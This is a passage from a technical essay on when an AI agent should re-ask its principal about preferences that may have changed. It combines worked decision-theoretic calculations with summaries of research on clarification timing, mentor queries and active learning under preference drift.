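This is just below the cost of 0.15, so the question is no longer worth asking unless the answer is used a fifth time. If the answer lost a third or more of its validity with each use, the total gain could never exceed 0.15, however many times it was used.

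The discount matters more when the agent uses the answer less often. With λ = 0.02 a month, an answer's advantage over a guess takes about five and a half months to fall by 20%. The discount can therefore reverse the decision for a principal who flies twice a year, but it makes almost no difference over four flights for one who flies every week.

Active Preference Acquisition also never repeats a question, because it removes an attribute from its list of possible questions once it has an answer. If the agent could ask again in the example with a 20% loss, it would do best to ask once every nine uses. The average net gain would then be only about 0.007 per use. An agent that assumed the preference never changed would expect nearly 0.05 per use over a long period, greatly overestimating how useful its questions are.

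Drift also affects when an agent should first ask. The reference method never asked about one of these reuse-dependent preferences before the first task that needed it. Wang and colleagues explain that it was programmed to wait whenever waiting and asking early were equally good, so its behaviour shows only that early questions were unnecessary. When preferences drift, waiting has an advantage, because the preference has no time to change before the agent first uses the answer.

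### Waiting for the principal to speak up

The agent could avoid routine questions if the principal told it whenever she changed her mind. She knows when this happens, whereas the agent has to guess from how much time has passed. Reis draws a similar distinction for firms. A producer who pays for information updates revises her plan on dates she chose in advance, whatever has happened since, while one who can always see the market acts when something important changes. The principal can always see her own wishes, so she can send updates when they are most useful.

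Suppose she promptly reports three quarters of her changes of mind. Only a quarter then go unreported, so κ falls to a quarter of its old value. The best interval doubles, from four months to eight, and the loss from questions and stale answers halves. Her reports therefore reduce the need for questions but don't remove it unless she reports every change.

Her silence is also informative if she usually reports changes. Suppose λ = 0.02 a month and she reports three quarters of her changes. Six months without a report then lowers the chance that an answer that was accurate when she gave it is now out of date from 10.7% to 2.9%. If she has forgotten giving the instruction, her silence is uninformative and the chance stays at 10.7%.

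Forgetting is a serious problem because the principal may not know which of her old answers the agent still uses. She might mention that half her staff now work from home on Fridays without remembering that she once told the agent to order lunch for twenty every day. Only the agent knows which of her instructions the change affects, so it should check its stored answers against such remarks. When it does ask, it can show her which answers it is relying on. An average reporting rate can also be misleading. If she reports every change to her diet and none to her budget, the agent can stop asking about her diet but should ask about her budget as often as before.

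*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight people using commercial AI agents. One agent let users take control at any moment, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to check its work. The study concerned the agent's mistakes rather than changes in users' wishes, and users watching for errors have a harder task than users who have simply changed their minds. Still, it suggests that people who are able to intervene won't necessarily do so at the right time.

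### Checking in the middle of a long task

Zhou and colleagues then modeled when an agent should ask a user to confirm its work during a task with many steps. In their first study, people usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

The model calculates the expected time from a confirmed step to the end of the task for each possible next check. If the work is correct at that check, the user spends only the time to confirm it. If it is wrong, the model adds the time to find the first error, correct it and redo the later steps, weighted by the chance that the error occurred at each step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and chooses the best next check from every starting point.

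For example, suppose that two steps remain, and that confirming the work, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take a minute. If the agent gets each step right 85% of the time, the formula gives an average of 2.4 minutes with a single check at the end and 3.1 minutes with a check after each step. If it gets each step right only half the time, checking after each step is quicker, at 8.0 minutes compared with 8.5. (These figures leave out the time spent explaining corrections, which Zhou and colleagues note doesn't affect where the checks should go.)

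When errors are rare, the formula gives another square-root rule. Let c be the time a confirmation takes, q the chance of an error at each step, and w the time needed to inspect or redo one step. Fixing an error takes about w for every step in the interval, because the user inspects the steps up to the error and the agent redoes the rest. The best number of steps between checks is therefore about √(c/(qw)). If a confirmation takes 20 seconds, the error rate is 2% per step, and inspecting or redoing a step takes 5 seconds, the agent should ask about every 14 steps.

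In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The simulation fixed the agents' speed and accuracy, which let Zhou and colleagues isolate the effect of timing. This is good evidence that checking during a task is better than checking only at the end when errors build up.

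It is weaker evidence about changing wishes, because the model assumes that a task has a clearly right result and that once the user has confirmed a step, all the earlier steps are correct. That is reasonable if only the agent can make mistakes and the task takes half an hour. But if a project lasts for months, the principal may approve the third step in January and want something different by the time the agent reaches the ninth. A designer could adapt the model by treating each confirmation as less reliable as it ages, but the amount of work needed to redo old steps would then also depend on which of them her new wishes affect.

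### How quickly people tire of questions

The evidence on fatigue is limited. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, one of the eight participants said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". But the main study compared occasional checks only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show how many checks are too many. The HabitLab experiment was larger, and its results suggest that people may dislike being asked on every visit but still value an occasional question.

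Tired people may also give worse answers, which may be one reason many participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants almost never went back when a window asked them to confirm a choice. If principals respond to "Is this still right?" in the same way, a routine confirmation could make an old answer look fresh without making it more reliable.

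A designer can allow for fatigue by giving a question a larger penalty when it follows soon after the last one. Suppose the penalty is 2 points plus 4 points divided by the number of months since the previous question. With κ = 0.25, the best interval rises from 4 months to 5.3, and each question then carries a penalty of about 2.75 points. Using 2.75 in the square-root rule would give only 4.7 months, because the rule treats the penalty as fixed even though it grows when questions are more frequent.

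## Deciding whether to ask again before a commitment

A commitment differs from the weekly lunch order because nearly all the possible harm depends on what the agent does on one day. The agent in the office example has to decide, shortly before it signs the lease, whether the January answer is still good enough to act on.

We derived the rule and the worked figures by calculation, not from experiments. We assume that the principal switches between two wishes, A and B, at a constant rate λ, that both were equally likely before she first answered, and that the agent has one earlier answer and can reach her on the day it signs. L is the number of points lost by committing to the wrong option, and c is the number lost by asking.

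### When an answer is too old

An answer of age *a* is right with probability ½ + (½ − ε)e^(−2λa), as shown earlier. If the agent asks again and follows the new reply, it is right with probability 1 − ε. It should always follow the new reply, because a fresh answer is more reliable than an old one with the same noise. The difference between the two probabilities is the improvement from asking, so the agent should ask again when

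(½ − ε)(1 − e^(−2λa))L > c

This happens once the answer is older than

−ln[1 − c/((½ − ε)L)]/(2λ)

The table gives this age for λ = 0.02 a month and c = 2.

| Loss from a wrong commitment (L) | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 1.0 month | 1.3 months |
| 30 | 3.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 12.8 months | 17.3 months |
| 5 | 40 months | Never |

The January answer is too old by early February if 100 points are at stake, but lasts about thirteen months if only 10 are. Noise lengthens the time before the agent should ask again, because the new reply may be wrong too. If c is at least (½ − ε)L, the agent should never ask again, because even a completely outdated answer is right half the time.

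When the stakes are high, the limit on acceptable age is close to c/((1 − 2ε)λL), so raising the stakes tenfold cuts it to a tenth. Under the square-root rule for routine questions, the same increase would shorten the interval by a factor of only about three, because a shorter interval means asking more questions. Before a commitment, the agent asks at most one question, however strict the limit.

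In the office example, which began with uneven odds and 10% noise, the agent is 84% sure of A by July. It would follow a new reply, which would be right 90% of the time. Asking would therefore gain 6.1 points and lose 5, so the agent should ask again before signing, though the net gain is only 1.1 points. If λ were below about 0.017 a month, it should sign without asking.

The rule has a simpler form that works with any model of change. Let w be the chance that the old answer is wrong today. If a new reply would be more reliable than the old answer, the agent should ask when

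(w − ε)L > c

News that makes a reversal more likely, such as the client's move, raises w at once.

If her preference drifts gradually, the loss also depends on how far it has moved. Suppose she preferred A by exactly 10 points in January, and her preference follows a random walk with monthly steps of 3.3 points. Soon after a reversal, she prefers B only slightly, so choosing the wrong site loses very little. With c = 2, her answer lasts about 18 months, compared with 13 months under the switching model with L = 10.

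The noise in a new reply can also vary. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, study systems that pass some cases to a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system uses the expert's recent record to estimate whether the expert is currently more likely than the system to be right. With simulated experts, it did better than a system that didn't account for time.

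These tests concern changing reliability rather than changing wishes, because the correct diagnosis stays the same during the day. The system also learns whether the expert was right, whereas an agent can rarely check what its principal says she wants. But the comparison between two sources is still useful. Suppose the principal thought carefully in January, so her answer had only a 2% chance of being wrong, and by July that chance has risen to 12%. If she would reply in a hurry now, with a 15% chance of being wrong, the agent should trust the January answer even if she contradicts it. Asking her at that moment has no value, so the agent should wait until she has time to think.

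### When the switching rate is uncertain

An agent rarely knows λ exactly, so it should average the chance of a reversal over the rates it considers possible and use that average in the rule. The table shows how old an answer can be before the agent should ask again, assuming no noise and c = 2.

| Belief about λ (per month) | L = 100 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.02 | 1.0 month | 12.8 months |
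| 0 or 0.04, equally likely | 1.0 month | 20.1 months |
| 0.005, 0.02 or 0.08, equally likely | 0.6 months | 9.7 months |
| 0 with 75% probability, 0.16 with 25% | 0.5 months | Never |

At high stakes the limit comes early, when the chance of a reversal is still nearly proportional to λ, so only the average rate matters. When L = 100, for example, being unsure whether λ is 0 or 0.04 barely changes the limit. At low stakes the limit comes late, and by then a fast switcher's answer is already close to a coin toss and can't get much worse. The average chance of a reversal is then lower than it would be if every principal switched at the average rate, so the agent can rely on the answer for longer.

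A designer who thinks 0.02 is about right, but could be off by a factor of four in either direction, should have the agent ask sooner than a designer who is sure of 0.02. The average of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08 is 0.035, which is higher than 0.02 because the high guess raises the average more than the low guess lowers it.

The last row describes the mixed group from the section on measurement. Same-day and six-month answers can't distinguish this group from one where everyone's λ is 0.02. But at L = 10, the agent should ask again after thirteen months if everyone has that rate, and never if the group is mixed.

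The agent can also calculate how high λ must be to justify asking. For a six-month-old answer and L = 100, the break-even rate is 0.0034 a month, or one change of mind every 24 years on average. For L = 10 it is 0.043 a month. In the earlier example, a test with 100 repeated questions at each gap gave a confidence interval for λ from below zero to about 0.043. Over most of that interval, the agent should ask if L = 100 and should not ask if L = 10. It needs a more precise estimate mainly for stakes in between, such as L = 30, where the break-even rate of 0.012 is well inside the interval.

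### One early question, one late question, or both

So far the agent has only had to choose whether to ask again. It could also skip the January question and ask for the first time in July, when the answer is certain to be current. But it would then spend six months on surveys, negotiations and paperwork without knowing which site she wanted.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely in January and that her answers contain no noise. As before, λ = 0.02, L = 100 and c = 2. Preparation for one site is useless for the other, and the agent loses 3 points for each month of preparation it doesn't use. We also assume that both sites are still available in July and that the agent can switch without delay.

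- If the agent asks only in January, it prepares for the site she names and signs for it. There is a 10.7% chance that she now wants the other site, so the expected loss is 10.7 points plus 2 for the question.
- If it asks only in July, it has to guess which site to prepare for. It always signs for the right one, but half the time it throws away 18 points of preparation.
- If it asks both times, it signs for the right site and wastes its preparation only if she has changed her mind.

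| When the agent asks | Questions | Wasted preparation | Wrong lease | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January only | 2 | 0 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| July only | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11.0 |
| January and July | 4 | 1.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
| January, April and July | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Asking twice roughly halves the loss, because the agent can use the early answer to guide its preparation and the late one to avoid committing to the wrong lease. A third question in April would let the agent change course sooner if she had changed her mind, but that would save less than half a point on average, and asking takes off 2 points.

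This result doesn't depend on knowing λ precisely. Asking in both January and July is better than asking in only one of those months for any rate between about 0.004 and 0.125 a month. The July question isn't worthwhile if she changes her mind less often than that, and the January question isn't worthwhile if she changes it more often, because her January answer then predicts her July preference too poorly to guide the preparation. The January question also isn't worthwhile if the wrong preparation wastes less than about 0.85 points a month.

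Noise in her answers reduces the advantage. If 10% of them are wrong, the expected losses are 20.5 points for asking only in January, 21.0 for asking only in July and 18.5 for asking in both months. The agent sometimes signs for the wrong site after a fresh answer or abandons good preparation because she misspoke.

### What late information costs an agent

The figure of 3 points a month was an assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done when an AI agent learns a missing detail late. They took 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed some information, and supplied that information at a set point while the agent worked. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment separated the effect of timing from an agent's skill at noticing that something was missing.

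The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use software tools in short tasks, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The missing information was the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context.

Gulati and colleagues first measured how many actions each model needed when it had full instructions. They then supplied the missing detail, as an ordinary message from the user, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with the detail never supplied. They ran each version three times per model, for a total of 6,048 runs. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the share of task–model pairs in which at least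 one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

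On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% points. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the models produced a different format by default. A message at 10% corrected this in time. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format. Information about inputs lost value more slowly, partly because an agent can often find the right data by exploring.

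Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of a clarification after a fraction t of the task, and C(t) the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information and can't be undone. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

A goal affects almost every later action, so C(t) rises quickly. A data source affects only the steps that use the data.

The sharp drop after 10% is based on only 18 task–model pairs from one benchmark, of which 14 succeeded with the message at 10% and 9 with the message at 30%. Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but their results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four kinds of information, including goals, gave a higher success rate when supplied at 90% than when never supplied. On TheAgentCompany, the models succeeded so rarely, even with full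 instructions, that the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

Late information also wasted work. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the message that it didn't take when it had full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration. They suggest that a constant 3 points a month is too simple for tasks in which the first few steps determine the rest. For those tasks, asking early would be worth more than in the office calculation.

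In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, three of the models could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so they may ask less often without that reminder. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals. However, the evidence that questions about goals must come early is mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information had no clear effect.

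More importantly for the office agent, the missing information never changed, so a message that was correct 10% of the way through the task was still correct at 90%. The experiment therefore measures the harm from learning something late, not from relying on an out-of-date answer, and on its own it can only favour asking early. To measure both harms, a researcher would have to change what the user wants during some runs and compare agents that ask at the start, just before an irreversible step, or at both points.

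### Asking a mentor when mistakes can't be undone

The threshold rule covers a single commitment. An agent that works for years may face thousands of irreversible choices, and it can't learn which ones are disastrous by trying them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. On its own it can only guess, so the researchers let it ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do.

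The theory began with *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which considers only safety. In each of T rounds, an agent observes a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The product of these chances over all rounds is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

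To use an answer in a new situation, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Suppose the mentor has shown it what to do in situation x′, and it now faces situation x. If it copies her action from x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what her own choice in x would give by at most

β × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant β. Similar situations therefore call for similar care, though the agent needn't know β.

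Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent can fail if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

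Small risks add up over many rounds. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with β = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least nine tenths of the sections, so it guesses wrongly in about 45% of rounds. Each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding one over the million rounds.

The same paper also has a positive result. The agent can do nearly as well as the mentor if her policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. More precisely, the family must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations drawn from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how varied the policies in a family can be. The algorithm has two parts:

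1. It gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor's past answers, and it asks at random from time to time to update these weights. This keeps the number of mistakes small.
2. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every stored case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This limits the harm from each mistake.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, when n features describe a situation, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks therefore approach zero. Gulati and colleagues cite this paper as proof that agents "must query at a linear rate or risk catastrophe", which describes the negative result, but they omit the positive one.

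The later paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world where the agent can never leave some states. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that traps itself early keeps accumulating regret. Both the regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" when n is large. To halve the share of rounds in which it asks, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

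They also list practical limits. The algorithm must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It must also be given the family of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to, and one part of it takes a lot of computation.

Both papers assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, which is their most important limitation for a principal whose wishes change. The 2024 paper lets the chances of catastrophe vary from round to round but keeps the mentor's policy constant. In the 2025 paper, the policy is fixed before the first round, and the mentor only reports it when asked. An agent that asked about a lease in January and followed this algorithm would treat a similar lease as familiar, no matter how much time had passed. It would still occasionally ask at random, but at a lower rate over longer periods.

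Adding the date to the description of each situation does not preserve the theorem's guarantee that the agent can ask less over time, even though a mentor who wants A in January and B in July would then be following one policy. The limit on the number of questions grows with the distance between the two most dissimilar situations, raised to the power n. With the date included, this distance increases every round, and the limit exceeds the number of rounds. This is our own reading of the formula, and it fits the result by Hanneke and colleagues that a learner facing steady drift keeps asking at a constant rate.

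A practical version of the algorithm could treat a case as familiar only if it resembles a past one and the principal's answer to that past case is recent enough for the stakes. The threshold rule gives the age limit, but nobody has proved a guarantee for the combination.

### Waiting, and steps the agent can undo

The agent can also wait and ask later, instead of asking or signing now. Suppose the principal has seen only floor plans, so her January answer had 20% noise, and a new answer today would have the same. She will visit both sites next month, which will reduce the noise to 5%. Waiting until then loses 4 points in extra rent, and asking still loses 2.

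The expected loss is 26.4 points if the agent signs on the January answer and 22 if it asks today. It is 11 if the agent waits and asks after the visits, because she can then answer from experience she doesn't have yet.

Economists have studied such choices since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* examined decisions that damage the natural environment. A government that preserves a wilderness can still develop it later, but it can't restore one that it has developed. If it expects to learn more about the wilderness's value, it has an extra reason to wait. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost–benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by waiting. It names three necessary conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility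 and an opportunity to learn.

In the office example, the quasi-option value is 15 points, because the expected loss from waiting a month would be 26 points instead of 11 if the principal learned nothing. Waiting would then be worse than asking today, since the agent would pay the extra rent and get no new information. Delay is therefore useful only if the agent can say what it or the principal will learn in the meantime.

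*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision and can't exceed it. Some of the paper's conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop instead of all or nothing, as an office agent might by leasing one floor now and the rest later. The term also has other meanings, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how this one relates to the option value in the literature on business investment.

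*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning more favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A firm whose lease is about to expire may be in a similar position, because it can't do without an office while it waits for better information.

The agent may also be able to make the commitment less final. Suppose the landlord offers a break clause, which lets the firm leave early. The clause takes off 4 points, but it reduces the loss from choosing the wrong site from 100 points to 20 if the principal notices the mistake in time. The table compares four actions in July, assuming her answers have 10% noise and ignoring preparation.

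| Action in July | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Sign on the January answer | 18.5 |
| Ask, then sign | 12.0 |
| Sign on the January answer with a break clause | 7.7 |
| Ask, then sign with a break clause | 8.0 |

The break clause is better than asking because it also protects the firm if the principal misspeaks. Once the agent has the clause, a mistake loses only 20 points, and asking again gains less than the 2 points it takes off. In general, the agent should give up k points to reduce the loss from a mistake from L to L′ if w(L − L′) > k, where w is the chance of a mistake. If answers are noiseless, asking is the best choice because it removes the risk at a loss of 2 points.

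### When the principal can't be reached

Suppose the agent wants to ask in July but the principal is ill or travelling. Her January answer had no noise, so there is a 10.7% chance it is now wrong, and signing loses 10.7 points on average. Each month of waiting loses 3 points, and she is equally likely to return at any time, after two months on average. Waiting until she returns and then asking loses 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 points on average, so the agent should wait. If she were likely to be away for four months on average, waiting would lose 14 points, and signing would be better. A break clause on the same terms as before would be better than either, with an expected loss of 6.1 points.

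Under these assumptions, the agent should either sign at once or wait until she returns. It has no reason to wait and then sign before she returns, because the old answer only gets less reliable and her return is no further away than before. In practice, the agent may come to expect a longer absence after a long silence, or the landlord may set a deadline. Either could justify signing after an initial wait.

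The agent can also decline to sign the lease. So far the wrong site has been worth nothing to her, so signing for the more likely site was never worse than signing for neither. Suppose instead that the right site is worth 100 points, no lease is worth 0, and the wrong site is worth −900 because it would ruin the firm. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 10%. If the agent relies on the January answer, that chance passes 10% after about five and a half months, so by July an agent that can neither ask nor wait should not sign.

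Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has to make many such choices without a mentor. In each round, it either abstains and earns zero or commits. Committing earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. The agent knows that committing is good in fully familiar situations, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if all the situations are far from familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret falls towards zero. An agent that abstains forever may miss a good opportunity every time, and it can't find out whether it is doing so without risking disaster.

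The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and it stops committing wherever the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. Its average regret falls towards zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

These results apply only in part to an agent whose principal is away. They assume that doing nothing is always safe, but the firm may lose its current office if the agent never signs. They also assume that the reward for committing in a given situation stays fixed. If the principal's wishes can change during a long absence, the trusted region should shrink as her last answers get older, even for decisions the agent has made many times before.

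A deputy may be able to answer for her. Even if he misjudges her wishes 8% of the time, he is more reliable than the January answer, and asking him gains 2.7 points, more than the 2 deducted for asking. The agent can also ask her in January what to do if it can't reach her before signing. That instruction can also go out of date, but her view on whether to wait or sign may last longer than her choice of site.

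## Choosing what to ask again and how to record the reply

By July, the office agent relies on the principal's old answers about the site, the length of the lease, the layout of the rooms and many smaller preferences. Asking her to repeat them all would waste her time and might produce careless replies, so the agent has to choose which ones to check.

### Ranking old answers

A simple way to rank old answers is to multiply the chance that each one is out of date by the points the agent would lose if it acted on that outdated answer. The table shows this product for three answers, assuming that each wish flips at a rate of 0.02 a month and that her answers contain no noise.

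| Old answer | Age | Chance it is out of date | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, not B | 6 months | 10.7% | 100 | 10.7 |
| Open-plan rooms, not separate offices | 2 years | 30.9% | 10 | 3.1 |
| Ten-year lease, not five | 2 months | 3.8% | 40 | 1.5 |

The agent should ask about the site first, considering both how old each answer is and how much a mistake would matter. The answer about the rooms is the oldest, but a mistake there matters least. The length of the lease matters more than the rooms, but she answered that question only two months ago, so the agent should ask about the rooms before the lease.

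When answers are noiseless, asking removes the whole expected loss, so the agent can compare the loss in each row with the points lost by asking. If each question loses 2 points, the agent should ask about the site and the rooms but not the length of the lease. But if 1.5 of those points come from interrupting her, adding a question to a conversation that has already started loses only 0.5 points, and all three questions are worth asking.

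Noise multiplies each gain from asking in the table by 1 − 2ε. The questions keep the same order if ε is the same for all of them, but answers to close calls tend to be noisier. If she finds the room layout hard to decide and misreports her wish 30% of the time, the gain from asking about it falls from 3.1 points to 1.2, less than the gain from asking about the lease.

The chances in the table are based only on each answer's age, so the agent should adjust them when it learns something relevant. If the main client is moving, for example, the answer about the site becomes much less reliable, but the one about the rooms doesn't. The agent should also ask about the site before anything that depends on it. If the principal now wants site B, her views on arranging the rooms at site A no longer matter.

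### How old answers lead to the wrong questions

Ranking works when the agent can list the answers it relies on. Sometimes it has instead used many comparisons to infer a general rule, such as how the principal trades rent against commuting time. Agents usually choose further comparisons by active learning, which picks the question expected to reveal the most given all the answers so far. If the principal has changed her mind, her old answers distort both the agent's estimate of the rule and its choice of questions.

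Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, measured this harm in simulations. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases by adding up their features with personal weights, and changed those weights once during a series of up to 50 questions. The change took one of four forms:

- The person ignored every feature except the one that had mattered most.
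- The person ignored every feature except one chosen at random.
- The person went from using one feature to using all of them.
- The person adopted an entirely new set of weights.

Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. A "version-space" method chose the pair on which its current estimate was closest to undecided. A Bayesian method chose the pair whose answer was expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. For every method, they fitted a rule to all the answers so far and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged each result over 50 simulated people.

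Before the change, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards, the results depended heavily on the number of features. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. It overtook random questions within about ten more questions if the person narrowed her attention to her most important feature after question ten, and within about twenty if her weights changed completely. With ten features, the same narrowing after 20 or 30 questions left both active methods no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the run. A complete change of weights had a similar effect. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' dependence on earlier answers. They expect active learning to recover eventually, but only after more than 50 questions, and most people use it because they can't ask that many.

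In separate tests, the simulated people's weights varied at random from one question to the next, and active learning did better than random questions only if the variation was small. Errors in the answers did less harm, and the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when errors were common.

Random questions solve only part of the problem, because the agent still learns from outdated answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving answers less weight as they age. They didn't test either remedy, and they note that most such remedies require the designer to know in advance what kind of instability to expect.

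An agent can also miss a change because it never asks about the preference that changed. Active learning usually concentrates on cases the agent is unsure about. Žliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) point out in *Active learning with evolving streaming data* that it therefore misses changes in cases that seem settled. Suppose the principal said in January that she didn't care about parking, but has since hired several people who drive to work. An agent that is unsure only about rent and commuting time may never ask about parking again. Žliobaite and colleagues report that their strategies, which choose some questions at random, react well to unexpected changes wherever they occur.

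An agent should therefore choose some questions without regard to earlier answers. Suppose it has ten settled preferences and asks four questions a year to check them. If it picks a preference at random each time, it has a 34% chance of checking any given one within a year. If it works through the list in order, it checks them all within two and a half years. Ranking by expected loss has a similar effect, because every answer becomes less reliable with age, but it depends on the agent's estimates of λ. Random or rotating checks protect against a preference that changes faster than the agent believes.

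The agent can also ask more often when it has reason to think something has changed. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes a schedule by Castellani and colleagues that raises the rate of questions after a detected change, then lowers it below normal for a time before restoring it. For example, an agent that normally asks one question a week could ask three a week for four weeks after its principal reverses a decision, then one every two weeks for the next sixteen. It would still ask 20 questions in 20 weeks, but 12 of them would come in the first four weeks, when it had the most to learn.

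### Wording the question

The shortest way to check the January answer is to ask, "Do you still want site A?" The principal can reply in a second, but the question gives her no new information. If the landlord has raised the rent and she hasn't heard, she may say yes to an office she would reject at the new price.

With a fuller question, the agent reminds her what she said and tells her what has changed: "In January you chose A over B, to be near your clients. A's rent has since gone up from £30,000 to £45,000 a month. Which do you want now?" She can then apply her wishes to the current facts. But the reminder may influence her reply. People tend to stay too close to a figure or choice they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and she may repeat "A" mainly because the question mentioned it.

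There is little direct evidence on how strongly such reminders anchor people. Keswani and colleagues warn that moral judgements may depend on the order of the questions, but they didn't simulate this. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system that made people accept each new version of a company's terms before they could continue. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. That speed and the kidney participants' habit of confirming their choices are both consistent with automatic agreement, but neither proves it. The kidney participants may have meant their first choice, and people may treat a page of legal terms differently from a question about their own office.

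Even moderate anchoring would make a "yes" much less informative. Suppose there is a 10.7% chance that the principal now wants B, and that if she does, she will still say "yes" to A half the time out of habit. After a "yes", the chance that A is the wrong site falls only to 5.6%, about the same as for an unprompted answer that is three months old. An agent that treated her "yes" as completely fresh would be overconfident. With 100 points at stake, the question gains 5.3 points instead of 10.7. Asking loses 2 points, so the question would gain less than it loses if she said "yes" out of habit more than 81% of the time when she wanted B. A "no" would be strong evidence of a change, since habit makes her less likely to say it.

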